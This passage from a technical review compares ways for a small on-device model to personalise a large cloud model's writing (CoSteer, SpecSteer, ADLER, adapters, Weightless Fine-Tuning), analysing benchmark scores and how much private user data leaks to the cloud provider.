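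*CoSteer* tested both remedies on personal writing, using Qwen2.5 1.5B to steer Llama 3.1 8B. The last row of the table shows Llama 3.1 8B steered by Llama 3.2 1B, a model from the same family.

| Version | Abstracts, ROUGE-1 | Abstracts, METEOR | Reviews, ROUGE-1 | Reviews, METEOR | Reddit posts, ROUGE-1 | Reddit posts, METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 39.33 | 29.41 | 34.58 | 22.10 | 26.93 | 21.82 |
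| Qwen 1.5B, intersection | 41.82 | 31.79 | 33.72 | 23.22 | 25.01 | 21.10 |
| Qwen 1.5B, byte-level | 42.84 | 32.03 | 33.58 | 23.50 | 23.29 | 20.14 |
| Llama 1B | 41.28 | 31.19 | 31.68 | 24.57 | 26.11 | 23.69 |

Both remedies clearly helped on abstracts. On reviews, ROUGE-1 fell slightly and METEOR rose. On Reddit posts, both measures fell, and the byte-level version lost more than 3.5 points of ROUGE-1, so the user would have done better with the large model alone. *CoSteer* presents the results as proof that steering works across model families, which is too generous given the Reddit scores.

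The different vocabularies may not explain the poor result on Reddit posts. The Qwen model was a better guide than the Llama model that shared the large model's vocabulary on abstracts and, by ROUGE-1, on reviews. When the Qwen model wrote Reddit posts on its own, giving it the user's past texts lowered its ROUGE-1 from 25.21 to 22.89, so a correction based on those texts was unlikely to help another model. In the SpecSteer experiments, a different Qwen model improved the same Llama model's Reddit posts. The choice of small model therefore seems to matter more than the choice between the two remedies, neither of which is consistently better.

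### Models that reason before they answer

*CoSteer*'s experiments included Qwen3 models, but with their reasoning mode switched off. The results therefore don't show how steering works when a model writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering.

If the small model steers only the answer, the large model may already have settled on a plan in its reasoning without the user's information. Asked to arrange a dinner, for example, it might decide on a quiet place near the station and begin a sentence describing one. Steering it towards "Gino's" at that point would come too late or make the message contradict itself.

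Steering the reasoning as well would bring in the user's information earlier. But it would also let a much weaker model interfere with the large model's reasoning, and the small model's output in response to pages of reasoning might have little to do with the user. The delay could be severe too, since 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take about three and a half minutes at CoSteer's measured speed. If the provider keeps the reasoning private, it can't be steered this way.

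The maths test by Yuan and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. Their large model wrote out its solutions step by step, and the small model supplied the correct private numbers along the way. But those solutions ran to a few hundred tokens, the Qwen2.5 models had no separate reasoning stage, and a number is either right or wrong. The test doesn't show whether a preference for short, informal emails would survive a long stretch of reasoning. Researchers could check this on an open-weight model by steering the reasoning, the answer or both, and comparing the results with the same model's output when the user's texts are in its prompt.

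## What the cloud can learn about the user

Methods that split the work between a device and the cloud claim that the cloud never receives the personal context. *CoSteer* calls this a "strict privacy boundary", and Lv and colleagues write that SpecSteer "keeps user context on device throughout inference". Both statements are true, but what the device sends depends on the predictions of a small model that reads that context.

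Suppose the dinner message from the SpecSteer section has reached "Let's meet at", and the small personalised model gives "Gino's" a probability of 0.80.

| Design | What the device sends | When the cloud learns of "Gino's" |
|---|---|---|
| CoGenesis | The small model's probabilities | Always, along with the runners-up |
| SpecSteer | Drafted tokens | Whenever the small model drafts it, even if the cloud rejects it |
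| CoSteer | Chosen tokens | Only if the name is in the message |

The classification of CoGenesis comes from two later privacy studies, *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* and one by Yuan and colleagues.

### Recovering a prompt from probabilities

*Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that a model's next-token probabilities can be used to recover much of the preceding text, often including a hidden prompt. Zhang and colleagues considered this risk when they proposed CoGenesis, and judged the design "sufficiently secure". They reasoned that such attacks rarely recovered a prompt exactly, and that their system used only the highest-ranked probabilities.

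The first reason is now weaker. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses the probabilities from many successive tokens instead of one. The attack recovered 51% of unseen prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. On coding prompts, the rate rose from 17% to 60%.

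The second reason still partly holds, because the attack needs hundreds or thousands of probabilities for each token, depending on the model. The researchers also trained it on two million prompts, most of them far shorter than someone's collected emails. Even so, a provider could train a similar attack on any small model with public weights.

### The audit

*Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage*, released in August 2026, measured how much private text the cloud could obtain while two models wrote an answer together. The researchers built two sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, one medical and one about everyday situations. The cloud model received the question and the options, but only the small model received a short private passage needed to answer it. GPT-5.4 proposed the essential phrases in each passage, and people checked them.

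In one medical example, the question is which drug would improve a man's overall survival. The passage describes him as a 70-year-old with severe congestive heart failure, and the correct answer is spironolactone.

The main measure is the share of essential tokens that appear among the 100 most probable tokens in at least one step of the answer. If the device uploads probabilities, these are the small model's top 100. If the device sends only chosen tokens, the cloud doesn't have the small model's predictions, so the measure uses the cloud model's own top 100, given the question and the text so far.

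In a 200-example test with 72B and 1.5B Qwen2.5 models, about 60% of the essential tokens were identified when the device uploaded probabilities, and about 50% when it sent only chosen tokens. On the full medical set, the figures were 56.6% and 43.0%.

The researchers then gave the 72B model the question and the lists and asked it to reconstruct the passage. Its reconstructions contained 41.1% of the passage's words when the lists came from uploaded probabilities and 39.2% when they came from the cloud's own predictions.

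### How much of this is leakage?

These figures are hard to interpret because the audit doesn't report what the cloud could have guessed from the question alone. A model answering a medical question will rank many medical words highly with or without a private passage. A 200-token answer also produces 20,000 list entries, which will include many ordinary words even after removing repeats.

Some of the essential phrases are ordinary too, such as "office", "treatment" and "visits" in the heart-failure example. A fair baseline would run the cloud model on the question without help and score its lists the same way. Reconstruction needs that control as well, since an invented case history would share many words with a real one.

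The measure can also miss leaks. Someone who knows what spironolactone is for could guess from the answer that the man has heart failure, even if neither word appears in the lists.

The audited system averages the two models' probabilities, with a weight of 0.7 on the small personalised model and 0.3 on the large one, instead of steering with the shared formula. The small model therefore influences every token, whereas the formula changes the large model's prediction only where the personal context makes a difference. Steering can reveal more there. The formula at strength 1 gives "Gino's" a probability of 0.89, compared with 0.56 under averaging. The audit's percentages could therefore be too high or too low for CoSteer and SpecSteer.

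### CoVeil

The same researchers propose a defence, CoVeil, which weighs each signal's usefulness against a privacy penalty before the device sends it. The penalty is a privacy weight, λ, times the difference between the small model's probability for a token and the large model's.

When the device uploads probabilities, CoVeil sends a token's probability only if that helps the leading token in the averaged prediction by more than the privacy cost. Sending the probability of any other token would reduce the leader's advantage. According to the published equations, the device therefore sends at most one probability at each step, that of the leading token v, and only if

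0.7 × 0.99 × P(v) > λ × |P(v) − L(v)|

The 0.99 assumes 100 candidate tokens. For "Gino's", the left side is 0.55 and the right side is 0.80 × λ, so the device sends the probability if λ is 0.5. If λ is 1, the device withholds it and the large model continues without the name.

On the medical questions, CoVeil reduced the share of essential tokens exposed from 56.6% to 13.7%, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. But the results are the same with λ set to zero, which gives privacy no weight, so the reduction comes from sending one probability instead of the whole list.

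It also comes from the measure counting only the tokens whose probabilities the device uploads, which with CoVeil are essentially the words of the answer. The cloud still has the answer and can compute its own top 100 tokens at each step. Measured on those tokens, the exposure was 43.0%. CoVeil therefore removes the additional leak from uploading probabilities, but at low values of λ the cloud still learns as much as it would from the chosen tokens.

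The words in the answer cover about 14% of the essential tokens, so most of the 43% in the audit comes from the cloud model's guesses. Some of those guesses depend on private details in the answer, but the model would make others from the question alone.

Protecting the chosen tokens is harder, because the device has to send something at every step. Here CoVeil replaces the best token with one that the private passage favours less. These are the results on the medical questions, in percent:

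| λ | Accuracy | Essential tokens exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.3 | 43.0 |
| 1 | 56.3 | 40.4 |
| 2 | 41.4 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 20.2 | 25.6 |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. At λ = 4, the private passage no longer helped the system answer, yet a quarter of the essential tokens still counted as exposed. This suggests that the exposure measure has a substantial background level, although the text at this setting was also far from normal, with chosen tokens ranking 48th on average.

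These results don't fit the printed equations well. The rule amounts to picking the token with the highest value of

(0.3 + λ) × L(v) + (0.7 − λ) × P(v)

At λ = 0.7, the small model drops out of the sum, so the device should pick the large model's highest-scoring token. The large model alone scored 35.6% on the everyday questions, but the reported accuracy at λ = 1 is 60.3%. The code may use a different rule, so the table is better evidence of the general trade-off than of this formula.

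### What rejected drafts reveal

In October 2026, Yuan and colleagues studied the transcript, their term for everything the cloud receives while an answer is being written. In their example, a user asks whether they can afford a $5,000 transfer. The small model, which has read the user's bank statement, drafts "Yes, your balance of $12,480 covers it". The cloud model rejects the draft and writes "It depends on your balance." The user sees an answer with no private information, but the provider has received the balance in the draft.

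Removing private details from the request doesn't stop the cloud from learning them, because the small model reads the original document before writing its drafts. In the extreme case, a small model could draft one word if a secret is "yes" and another if it is "no", and the cloud could reject either one. The answer would be the same in both cases, but the draft would reveal the secret.

In the hidden-code test from the SpecSteer section, no answer contained the six-digit code, but rejected drafts carried all six digits to the cloud in five of the 48 sessions. The researchers didn't count partial codes, so more sessions may have leaked some of the digits.

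This test used the standard acceptance rule, not SpecSteer's ratio test. The ratio test is designed to accept private details, so a code might appear in SpecSteer's answer more often. SpecSteer's device still sends the cloud every draft to check, including the many tokens that the user never sees. Lv and colleagues suggest adding other privacy techniques to protect the output tokens, but don't test any.

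### Sending only the answer so far

Yuan and colleagues' own protocol, ADLER, avoids the problem by having the cloud write the drafts:

1. The cloud model writes up to eight tokens and sends them to the device, along with its 64 highest probabilities at each position.
2. The device combines these probabilities with the small model's predictions and chooses its own token at each position.
3. As long as its choices match the cloud's tokens, the device sends nothing.
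4. At the first difference, or after eight tokens, the device sends the answer so far and the cloud continues from there.

Each message the device sends to the cloud is the beginning of the final answer, and where it stops depends only on where the answer departs from the cloud's draft. If the cloud writes "It depends" and the device prefers "Yes", the cloud receives only "Yes". Anyone with the request, the cloud's replies and the final answer could work out every message the device sent, so the messages reveal nothing beyond what those three already contain. The researchers confirmed this by reconstructing all 57,372 test transcripts from the same information.

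The guarantee holds even if the provider deliberately returns false probabilities. It doesn't cover timing, so a device that takes longer on some tokens could reveal something about what it is processing. The same guarantee applies to CoSteer's messages, because its device sends only the chosen tokens, but ADLER needs far fewer round trips.

This protocol protects only information that does not appear in the answer. When the researchers asked for the code and set no further limit, the code appeared in 46 of the 48 answers, so the cloud received it.

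### A budget for the answer

To limit what the answer reveals, ADLER compares it with a public reference, the text the device would have generated from the cloud's probabilities alone. At every token, the device computes the KL divergence between its steered prediction and the reference, and deducts it from a budget. If the full correction would exceed the remaining budget, the device weakens it to fit. Once the budget is used up, the rest of the answer follows the reference.

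The budget is measured in nats. In the earlier examples, correcting the sign-off at strength 1 uses 0.34 nats, so a budget of 4 nats would cover 11 such decisions. Raising the probability of "Gino's" from 0.002 to 0.89 uses 5.2 nats, which is more than the whole budget. The device would have to weaken that correction until the name had a probability of about 0.74, which would leave nothing for the sign-off.

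The budget also limits how well the cloud can guess a secret. A random six-digit code has a million possible values, so it contains ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats of information. If x is the cloud's chance of guessing the code after reading the answer, a budget of β guarantees that

x × ln(1,000,000 × x) + (1 − x) × ln(1 − x) ≤ β

to a very close approximation. At x = 0.336, the two terms are 4.28 and −0.27, which add up to about 4. A budget of 4 nats therefore limits the chance of a correct guess to 0.34.

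That is a weak guarantee for a bank code. The chance can be this high because the budget limits an average, so a system could reveal the whole code about a third of the time and nothing otherwise, and still stay within 4 nats. Keeping the chance below one in a thousand requires a budget of 0.006 nats, less than a fiftieth of what the sign-off uses.

In the test, the code did not appear in any answer with a budget of either 4 or 16 nats. The result at 16 is only an observation, because a budget above 13.8 nats guarantees nothing about a six-digit code. Ten answers about the same documents at 4 nats each could reveal up to 40 nats, so the device has to keep a running total for each document.

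### What the budget does to accuracy

The maths test described earlier shows how much accuracy can be lost by hiding private numbers from the cloud model, which saw placeholders instead. Under lenient scoring, sending the full problem to the cloud gave an accuracy of 0.92. ADLER without a budget reached 0.83 with the 0.5B model, up from 0.41 for that model alone, and 0.85 with the 1.5B model, up from 0.67.

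The answers used an average of 72 nats with the 0.5B model and 52 with the 1.5B model. With a budget of 16 nats, the 0.5B system's accuracy fell to 0.02, the same as the cloud model's without the numbers. Its accuracy was 0.07 at 32 nats and 0.53 at 64. The 0.5B model scored 0.41 by itself, so using the cloud with a budget of 32 nats or less was worse than not using it.

Small budgets fail here because a step-by-step solution uses private numbers throughout. Every answer used more than 16 nats. When the budget runs out partway, the solution goes back to placeholders and never reaches a numerical result.

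ADLER may make this worse by applying the strongest correction its budget allows at each token, without saving any for later. With the 0.5B model, numbers accounted for only 30% of the budget used. A device that kept its budget for the numbers might do better, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test this.

Short answers reveal less to the cloud. On questions about private documents, the median privacy loss with the 0.5B model was 10 nats, and a budget of 16 nats changed the scores little. On one of the two datasets, when the cloud received only the question, ADLER scored 0.157 with that budget and 0.158 without it, compared with 0.097 for the cloud alone. But the small model alone scored 0.150, so involving the cloud added little.

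The maths problems could also be solved without revealing the real numbers to the cloud. The cloud model wrote a short program using the placeholders, and the device ran it on the real numbers. This scored 0.69, well above the 0.5B model alone but below ADLER's 0.83. Similarly, the cloud could draft an email with a blank for the restaurant, and the device could fill it in. That would work for names, dates and a fixed sign-off, but not for a writing style that affects every sentence. Having the small model rewrite the cloud's draft is more flexible, but it scored only 0.36 on the maths test.

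### Why a personalised answer reveals something

If the cloud and the device write the text together, the cloud receives every word of the answer. A personalised answer reveals something about the user, because an answer that revealed nothing would be equally likely for anyone who made the same request.

A higher strength moves the text further from what the large model would have written, and this difference lets the cloud infer something about the user. The shared formula penalises KL divergence from the large model, and ADLER's budget limits almost the same divergence, with a close approximation in place of the large model's prediction. For a given correction, the formula achieves the highest average reward that the budget allows, but any strength that personalises the text also reveals something about the user.

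However, nats don't measure how much a disclosure matters. A very unusual sign-off could account for more nats than a diagnosis that was already fairly likely under the large model. The finished text may also reveal information it doesn't state. *PTP* (2026) trains a model to infer a prompt from the text of the response alone. A provider that hosts the large model and has a copy of the small one could generate steered responses for invented users and use them to train a similar attack.

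The cloud would learn less about the user if it helped write less of the text. In *CoGenesis*, Zhang and colleagues let the large model help with only the first 32 tokens of responses that usually ran to more than 500. The personalisation score was 7.98, compared with 7.76 for the fine-tuned small model alone and 8.20 with the large model's help throughout. About half of the benefit remained while most of the text stayed on the device. However, the score was lower with 16 tokens (7.84) than with eight (7.96), so differences of this size are partly noise.

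*CoSteer* suggests another safeguard, a filter on the device that checks for personal details before sending each token. Such a filter could reliably stop an account number. It could also stop "Gino's", and the user would then have to type the name in.

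## Comparison with fine-tuning and with personal data in the prompt

Steering with a small model keeps the user's data on the device, although the finished text reveals some of it. Whether that justifies the added complexity depends on the alternatives. A provider can put the data in the large model's prompt or fine-tune the large model on it, or the user can go without the large model. Newer methods try to match the effect of fine-tuning without a separate training run for each user, either by generating the adapter (the small set of added weights) or by correcting the large model's logits directly.

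| Option | Quality in tests | Data needed | Set-up for each user | Extra work while writing | Adding new data | Who can read the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, data in the prompt | Usually best on long texts | One example or stated preference | None | Reading the data at every request | Immediate | The provider |
| Large model, adapter trained on the user | Uneven; improves with more data | Dozens of texts | A training run and a stored adapter | Very little | Retrain | Whoever trains the model |
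| Large model, generated adapter | Similar to a trained adapter | A profile or some texts, plus other users' data | One pass through a second network | Very little | Another pass | Whoever runs the model |
| Weightless Fine-Tuning | Similar to fine-tuning on short texts | Up to 50 texts in tests | About 5% of fine-tuning's computation | Ten passes through the large model per token | Process the new texts | Whoever runs the model |
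| Small model alone | Weakest at writing, good at classification | One example, or dozens for fine-tuning | None, or a training run | Small model only | Immediate, or retrain | Only the user |
| Large model steered by a prompted small one | Usually between the small and large models that have the data | One example or stated preference | None | Two passes through the small model per token | Immediate | Only the user, but the output reveals some of them |
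| Large model steered by a fine-tuned small one | Little tested on one user's data | Dozens of texts | Training the small model | Two passes through the small model per token | Retrain | Only the user, but the output reveals some of them |

### Small models with the data, large models without them

Steering makes sense only if a large model without the user's data can still improve on a small model that has it. Lv and colleagues tested this in a pilot study for SpecSteer. They gave a 0.6B Qwen3 model and a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model the data of the 100 most active users in each task, and compared them with 32B models from the same families that received only the request.

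The small models used the data in four ways. Retrieval put the four most relevant past texts in the prompt, and LoRA fine-tuning trained the model on the users' history. The third way combined the two, and the fourth, RAFT, trained the model on prompts that contained retrieved texts. Training left out each user's ten latest items to imitate a model that is updated only periodically, while retrieval could search everything.

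The tests compared ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores for both model families on headlines, paper titles, tweets, abstracts, reviews and Reddit posts. The 32B model beat the best small version in 22 of the 24 comparisons, but half of those wins were by less than one point. On abstracts, for example, the 32B Qwen3 model had a ROUGE-1 of 40.18 and the best 0.6B version had 39.98. On reviews, their ROUGE-L scores were 14.78 and 14.69, although the large model was far ahead on ROUGE-1, at 31.18 to 24.42. The 32B models lost on ROUGE-L for Reddit posts with Qwen3 and for paper titles with Qwen2.5.

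Lv and colleagues conclude that retrieval and fine-tuning cannot make up for a small model's limited capacity. That is a reasonable reading of the review scores, but the margins on titles and abstracts are too small to support it. The comparison somewhat favours the small models because it uses the best of the four versions for each score, chosen after the fact. No version was reliably best. Retrieval raised the 0.6B model's score on titles from 44.98 to 48.03 but lowered the 1.5B model's from 44.94 to 43.01.

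Classification gave the opposite result. The 32B Qwen3 model chose the user's tag for a film 16% of the time, and the fine-tuned 0.6B model did so 85% of the time. In predicting star ratings, the 1.5B model with fine-tuning and retrieval was off by 0.23 stars on average, compared with 0.41 for the 32B model. The 85% overstates how well the fine-tuned model tagged films, because its F1, which in LaMP counts rare tags as much as common ones, was only 0.16. It probably chose common tags most of the time. Even so, there is little reason to use a large model to sort someone's mail if it has no access to how they sorted it before.

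The large model's advantage in writing also depends on the small model's size. In the main SpecSteer experiment, an 8B model with the user's texts outscored the 32B model without them on abstracts and reviews, and came within half a point of it on Reddit posts.

### Steering and other uses of the same small model

*CoSteer* compares its method on LongLaMP with three other ways to use the small model. In the first, a fine-tuned small model writes alone. In the second, proxy-tuning uses the same fine-tuned model. In the third, the original small model amplifies the effect of the user's texts on its own output. Across five model pairs with nine scores each, CoSteer had the highest score in 34 of 45 comparisons, tied for first in one and lost ten. It lost five to the fine-tuned small model, three to proxy-tuning and two to amplification.

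In some of these losses, the steered model was much larger than the fine-tuned model that beat it. On reviews, the fine-tuned 0.6B Qwen3 model had a METEOR score of 19.91, while the 8B model steered by the prompted 0.6B model had 18.47. On abstracts, a fine-tuned 1B Llama model had a ROUGE-L score of 26.67, compared with 24.97 for the steered 8B model.

The fine-tuning data make these results hard to apply to personalisation. The researchers trained each small model on 1,000 random examples per task, pooled across users. A model trained that way can learn what product reviews look like but not how one person writes them. CoSteer's small model had five of the user's own texts in its prompt. The test therefore compares training for a task with reading personal texts, so it gives little evidence about how best to use one person's data. An impersonal model still won five times, which suggests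 that the scores partly depend on knowing the format.

Pooled training may explain why proxy-tuning did so little for the large model. Proxy-tuning raised the 7B model's ROUGE-1 by about one point on abstracts and lowered it by about half a point on reviews and Reddit posts. It ran at strength 1, while CoSteer ran at about 1.78, according to its equations. Strength alone can't explain CoSteer's advantage, because LightCoSteer also beat proxy-tuning on all three scores at a strength of about 0.48.

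How well amplification worked depended on the model's size. A 7B model that amplified its own response came within 1.2 points of the steered 32B model on all nine scores, and within 0.6 points on six of them, so the 32B model added very little. With the 0.6B model, amplification lowered ROUGE-1 on abstracts from 42.48 with a plain prompt to 31.42, even at the best of the three strengths the researchers tried. A laptop that can run a 7B model may not need the cloud for this kind of writing, but a phone limited to a 0.6B model can't rely on amplification.

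### SpecSteer's wider comparison

Lv and colleagues also compared SpecSteer with seven other personalisation methods. Two differ only in how they retrieve past texts, and another writes a profile of the user and puts it in the prompt. The rest fine-tune the model or adjust its decoding. One of these, CoPe, amplifies the effect of fine-tuning. SpecSteer had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L on all three LongLaMP tasks. The next-best ROUGE-1 score was 40.13 on abstracts (1.2 points lower than SpecSteer's), 28.54 on reviews (4.5 lower) and 28.20 on Reddit posts (2.6 lower).

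However, the rivals seem to have run on the 0.6B model alone, while SpecSteer also used a 32B model. The scores for one retrieval method are identical to those of the small model with context in the main experiment, and Lv and colleagues describe the rivals as ways to improve the small model. The 32B model by itself, without user data, already beats every rival on ROUGE-1, so much of SpecSteer's lead comes from the 32B model. The comparison does not show how SpecSteer would do against CoPe or a written profile on a 32B model.

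Lv and colleagues point out that the rival methods could also produce SpecSteer's drafts, and they tested this with LoRA fine-tuning. The fine-tuned 0.6B model failed badly, as the SpecSteer section described, but fine-tuning improved the 1.5B model, so the larger drafter is a fairer test. With the fine-tuned 1.5B model, the system scored 39.46 on abstracts and 32.87 on reviews, within 0.3 points of its scores when the same model was prompted with retrieved texts instead. On Reddit posts it scored 28.13, about two points lower than with retrieved texts and one point lower than the 32B model alone. On this evidence, fine-tuning the small model has no benefit over prompting it with retrieved texts.

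### Retrieval or an adapter for each user

If the large model is allowed to use a person's data, the data can go into its prompt or its weights. Tan, Zeng and colleagues set out the standard way of putting the data into the weights in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024). Their method, OPPU (One PEFT Per User), trains a separate adapter on each person's history and attaches it to a shared model. They wanted to give users ownership of their personalised model and to capture patterns across a whole history that a few retrieved examples might miss. OPPU can also be combined with retrieval, and the advantage of the combination grew with the length of the user's history.

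Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tested the two approaches on the seven LaMP tasks. Compared with the model without personal data, retrieval improved results by 14.92% on average, training an adapter for each user by only 1.07%, and using both by 15.98%. Fine-tuning helped more when users had more data, so Salemi and Zamani recommend retrieval for new users in particular.

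One likely reason for the gap is that retrieval can find the past text most relevant to the request. If the user has already written a headline about the same election, the model can copy its form. An adapter has to compress the whole history into a general tendency, and a few dozen texts provide little training for that. Retrieval can also use a new text as soon as the user writes it. Both approaches keep each user's data separate, but whoever runs the model can read the data.

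According to *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026), prompting works well with large models but lags behind fine-tuning with small ones, such as those on phones. But the paper describes training an adapter for each user on a phone as generally infeasible, because even a tiny adapter requires sending gradients back through the whole model.

Earlier combinations gave the full history to both the adapter and the retrieval program. *Fast and Accurate* (2026) proposes dividing the work between them instead. Adding fine-tuning to retrieval gained only about one percentage point in Salemi and Zamani's tests, so there should be room for a better division.

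Adapters carry their own privacy risk, since someone who obtains one may be able to extract parts of its training text. *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* found this risk to be lower than with standard fine-tuning, though some design choices unexpectedly increased memorisation. A prompted small model avoids this risk because no weights are trained on the user's texts.

### Adapters that a second network writes

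The main drawback of OPPU is that it needs a training run for every user. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces these runs with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The method, Profile-to-PEFT, first has the large model summarise the user's history and adds the past items most relevant to the request. An embedding model turns this text into a list of numbers, and the hypernetwork turns the numbers into a full set of LoRA weights in one pass. The researchers trained the hypernetwork on many users so that the generated adapters would predict what those users wrote next. It can serve new users without further training, and it produces an adapter 33 times as fast as OPPU.

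With Qwen2.5 7B on six writing tasks, generated adapters had the highest average ROUGE-1, at 0.322. The average was 0.312 with a written profile in the prompt, 0.310 with the full history in the prompt, 0.301 with either retrieval or OPPU, and 0.287 without personal data.

That lead comes from the tweet task, where generated adapters scored 0.442 and the written profile 0.378. On the other five tasks, both averaged 0.299. On abstracts, reviews and Reddit posts, the tasks closest to the steering experiments, the written profile averaged 0.310, compared with 0.282 for generated adapters and 0.272 for OPPU. OPPU had the best score on abstracts, but on Reddit posts it scored 0.208, below the 0.283 of the model without personal data.

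Speed is a stronger argument for adapters. With the full history in its prompt, the model took 462 milliseconds per request, compared with 36 for OPPU, 40 for generated adapters and 32 without personal data. Retrieval narrows the difference, since a prompt with two past items took 45 milliseconds.

A generated adapter may also contain less about the user than its scores suggest. *PROTTT* (Park, Bhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Profile-to-PEFT on a 0.6B Qwen3 model with and without user information. One task was to predict which arguments would persuade a user of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The adapters' AUC was 0.570 with the user's profile and history and 0.571 with both left empty (guessing scores 0.5). On star ratings, the average error was 1.216 with the data and 1.236 without. Nearly all the benefit came from what the hypernetwork had learned about the task.

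This may not hold for the 7B model. Tan and colleagues also tested an adapter trained on the tasks without any user's context, and it averaged 0.295 on their writing tasks, compared with 0.322 for the generated adapters. But they did not include the empty-profile control, which is very easy to run.

### ProTTT: a head start for fine-tuning

Park and colleagues' own method, ProTTT, goes back to training on each user's history but makes the training short. It starts from a shared adapter that earlier training has prepared to learn about a new user quickly, whereas ordinary fine-tuning starts from an adapter that contains no information about people.

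During that preparation, the program trains the adapter to predict the next token in a training user's history, with one update for each chunk of up to 2,048 tokens. It then checks how well the updated model reproduces a written profile of the user, and adjusts the shared starting point to improve this result in later rounds. For a new user, the program runs only the short updates on the history. When the user writes more, it continues from the current adapter without reprocessing old texts.

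With the 0.6B Qwen3 model, ProTTT scored 0.624 on the persuasion task, compared with 0.524 for an ordinary adapter trained on the user's data and 0.475 with the full history in the prompt. ProTTT's prepared adapter scored 0.518 before training on the user's data, so the user's history clearly mattered here. On star ratings, the average error was 0.767 with ProTTT, 1.804 with the ordinary adapter and 0.892 with the full history. Retrieval still did best on one of the four tests, recommendations that had to match a user's preferences, where it was right 49% of the time and ProTTT 33%.

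Learning from a user's history took 2.8 seconds on a data-centre processor, compared with 11.7 seconds for the ordinary adapter. Each request then took 26 milliseconds, compared with 274 milliseconds when the prompt included the full history.

Heavy personal training can also damage a small model. Training the ordinary adapter on 100 items lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, from 47.4% to 39.7%, and 74% of the model's answers to everyday requests ran until they hit the length limit. ProTTT lowered MMLU accuracy to 43.2%, or to 45.7% with the adapter's effect scaled down by a quarter. In proxy-tuning, some of this damage would reach the large model's output through the correction.

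ProTTT's main tests involved judgments and recommendations and used models with at most 1B parameters, so they provide little evidence about whether ProTTT would help a large model write an email. They do suggest that ProTTT is a better way to prepare a small personalised model for steering, since a prompted 0.6B model made poor use of a long history and ProTTT's updates take only seconds, at least on fast hardware.

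### Weightless Fine-Tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but users notice only the resulting change in its predictions. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) estimates that change directly and adds it to the logits. Like steering, the method does this at every token and changes no weights, but its correction comes from the large model itself and imitates the effect of training on the user's texts rather than putting them in the prompt.

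The method starts by measuring the model's errors on something the user wrote. Suppose an old email ends with "Cheers", and the model gave "Regards" a probability of 0.60, "Cheers" 0.10 and "Sincerely" 0.30. Each token's error, called its residual, is 1 minus its probability if the user chose it and 0 minus its probability otherwise. Here the residuals are −0.60 for "Regards", +0.90 for "Cheers" and −0.30 for "Sincerely". Ordinary fine-tuning uses these same residuals to adjust the model.

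The harder part is working out what correcting the old email would do to the new one. Zhang and colleagues run the model ten times on both texts with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. In each run, they switch off the same parts for both texts. If the logit of "Cheers" usually rises by 0.5 in the new email when it rises by 1 in the old one, the two positions evidently rely on some of the same weights, and fine-tuning on one would affect the other. The program estimates this relationship, M, by regression and changes the new logits by

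step size × sum over positions in the old text of (M × residual)

With a step size of 1 and an M of 0.5, the old sign-off adds 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 to the logit of "Cheers", which multiplies that word's probability by 1.57 before renormalising. The real program takes 400 steps of size 0.005 and recalculates the residuals after each one, so the correction shrinks as the predictions approach what the user wrote.

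M provably matches the effect of a fine-tuning step if the changes are small enough for the logits to respond linearly, dropout disturbs all weights equally and independently, and the number of runs is large. Ten runs are few for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, and the program also simplifies M by ignoring how one token's logit in the old text affects a different token's logit in the new one. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method works.

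When the researchers removed M and applied the residuals unchanged, average ROUGE-1 fell from 0.335 to 0.277, so the estimate improves the results. They also compared the method's correction with that of a real fine-tuning step for one author. The cosine similarity was 0.875 on the ten tokens that the method raised most and 0.601 on the top 50. A result for one author is weak evidence, but research on steering lacks such comparisons between a small model's correction and a large model's own.

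### How it compares with fine-tuning and prompting

The main tests used paper titles, headlines and tweets, with 50 authors for each. With Qwen3 8B, average ROUGE-1 was 0.335 for Weightless Fine-Tuning, 0.321 for LoRA fine-tuning on each author and 0.271 for a prompt with five excerpts by the author. With Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 0.287, 0.259 and 0.198, in the same order. LoRA fine-tuning scored higher than Weightless Fine-Tuning on titles with Qwen (0.461 against 0.440). Two readers compared 50 pairs of texts and, on average, preferred the style of Weightless Fine-Tuning to that of LoRA fine-tuning in 31. Random choices would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

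Prompting probably works better than these results suggest. The prompted 8B model scored 0.372 on paper titles, while in Lv and colleagues' pilot study a 0.6B Qwen3 model with no user data scored the equivalent of 0.450 on the same task. The two tests used different authors and sampling settings, but a gap that size suggests a poor prompt. The prompt told the model to imitate the author's style, which may be bad advice for writing a title. The results therefore support using the method in place of fine-tuning much more strongly than in place of putting the data in the prompt.

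Zhang and colleagues estimate that the method matches fine-tuning with less than 7% of the computation, but this counts only the preparation. To generate text, the method needs ten passes through the model for every token, while a fine-tuned model needs one. Based on their estimates, the extra passes would cancel the saving after the user had generated about 600 texts as long as those in the training data, so the method suits someone who writes occasionally better than someone who uses an assistant all day.

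The researchers say the method needs no direct access to the weights, but it needs full logits from runs with matching dropout, which a hosted service would have to add as a special feature. The model must also process the user's texts. A device could avoid both problems by computing the correction with its own small model and using that correction to steer a large one, but ten passes through a 1B model take about as much computation as one pass through a 10B model.

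### What steering adds when the large model can read the data

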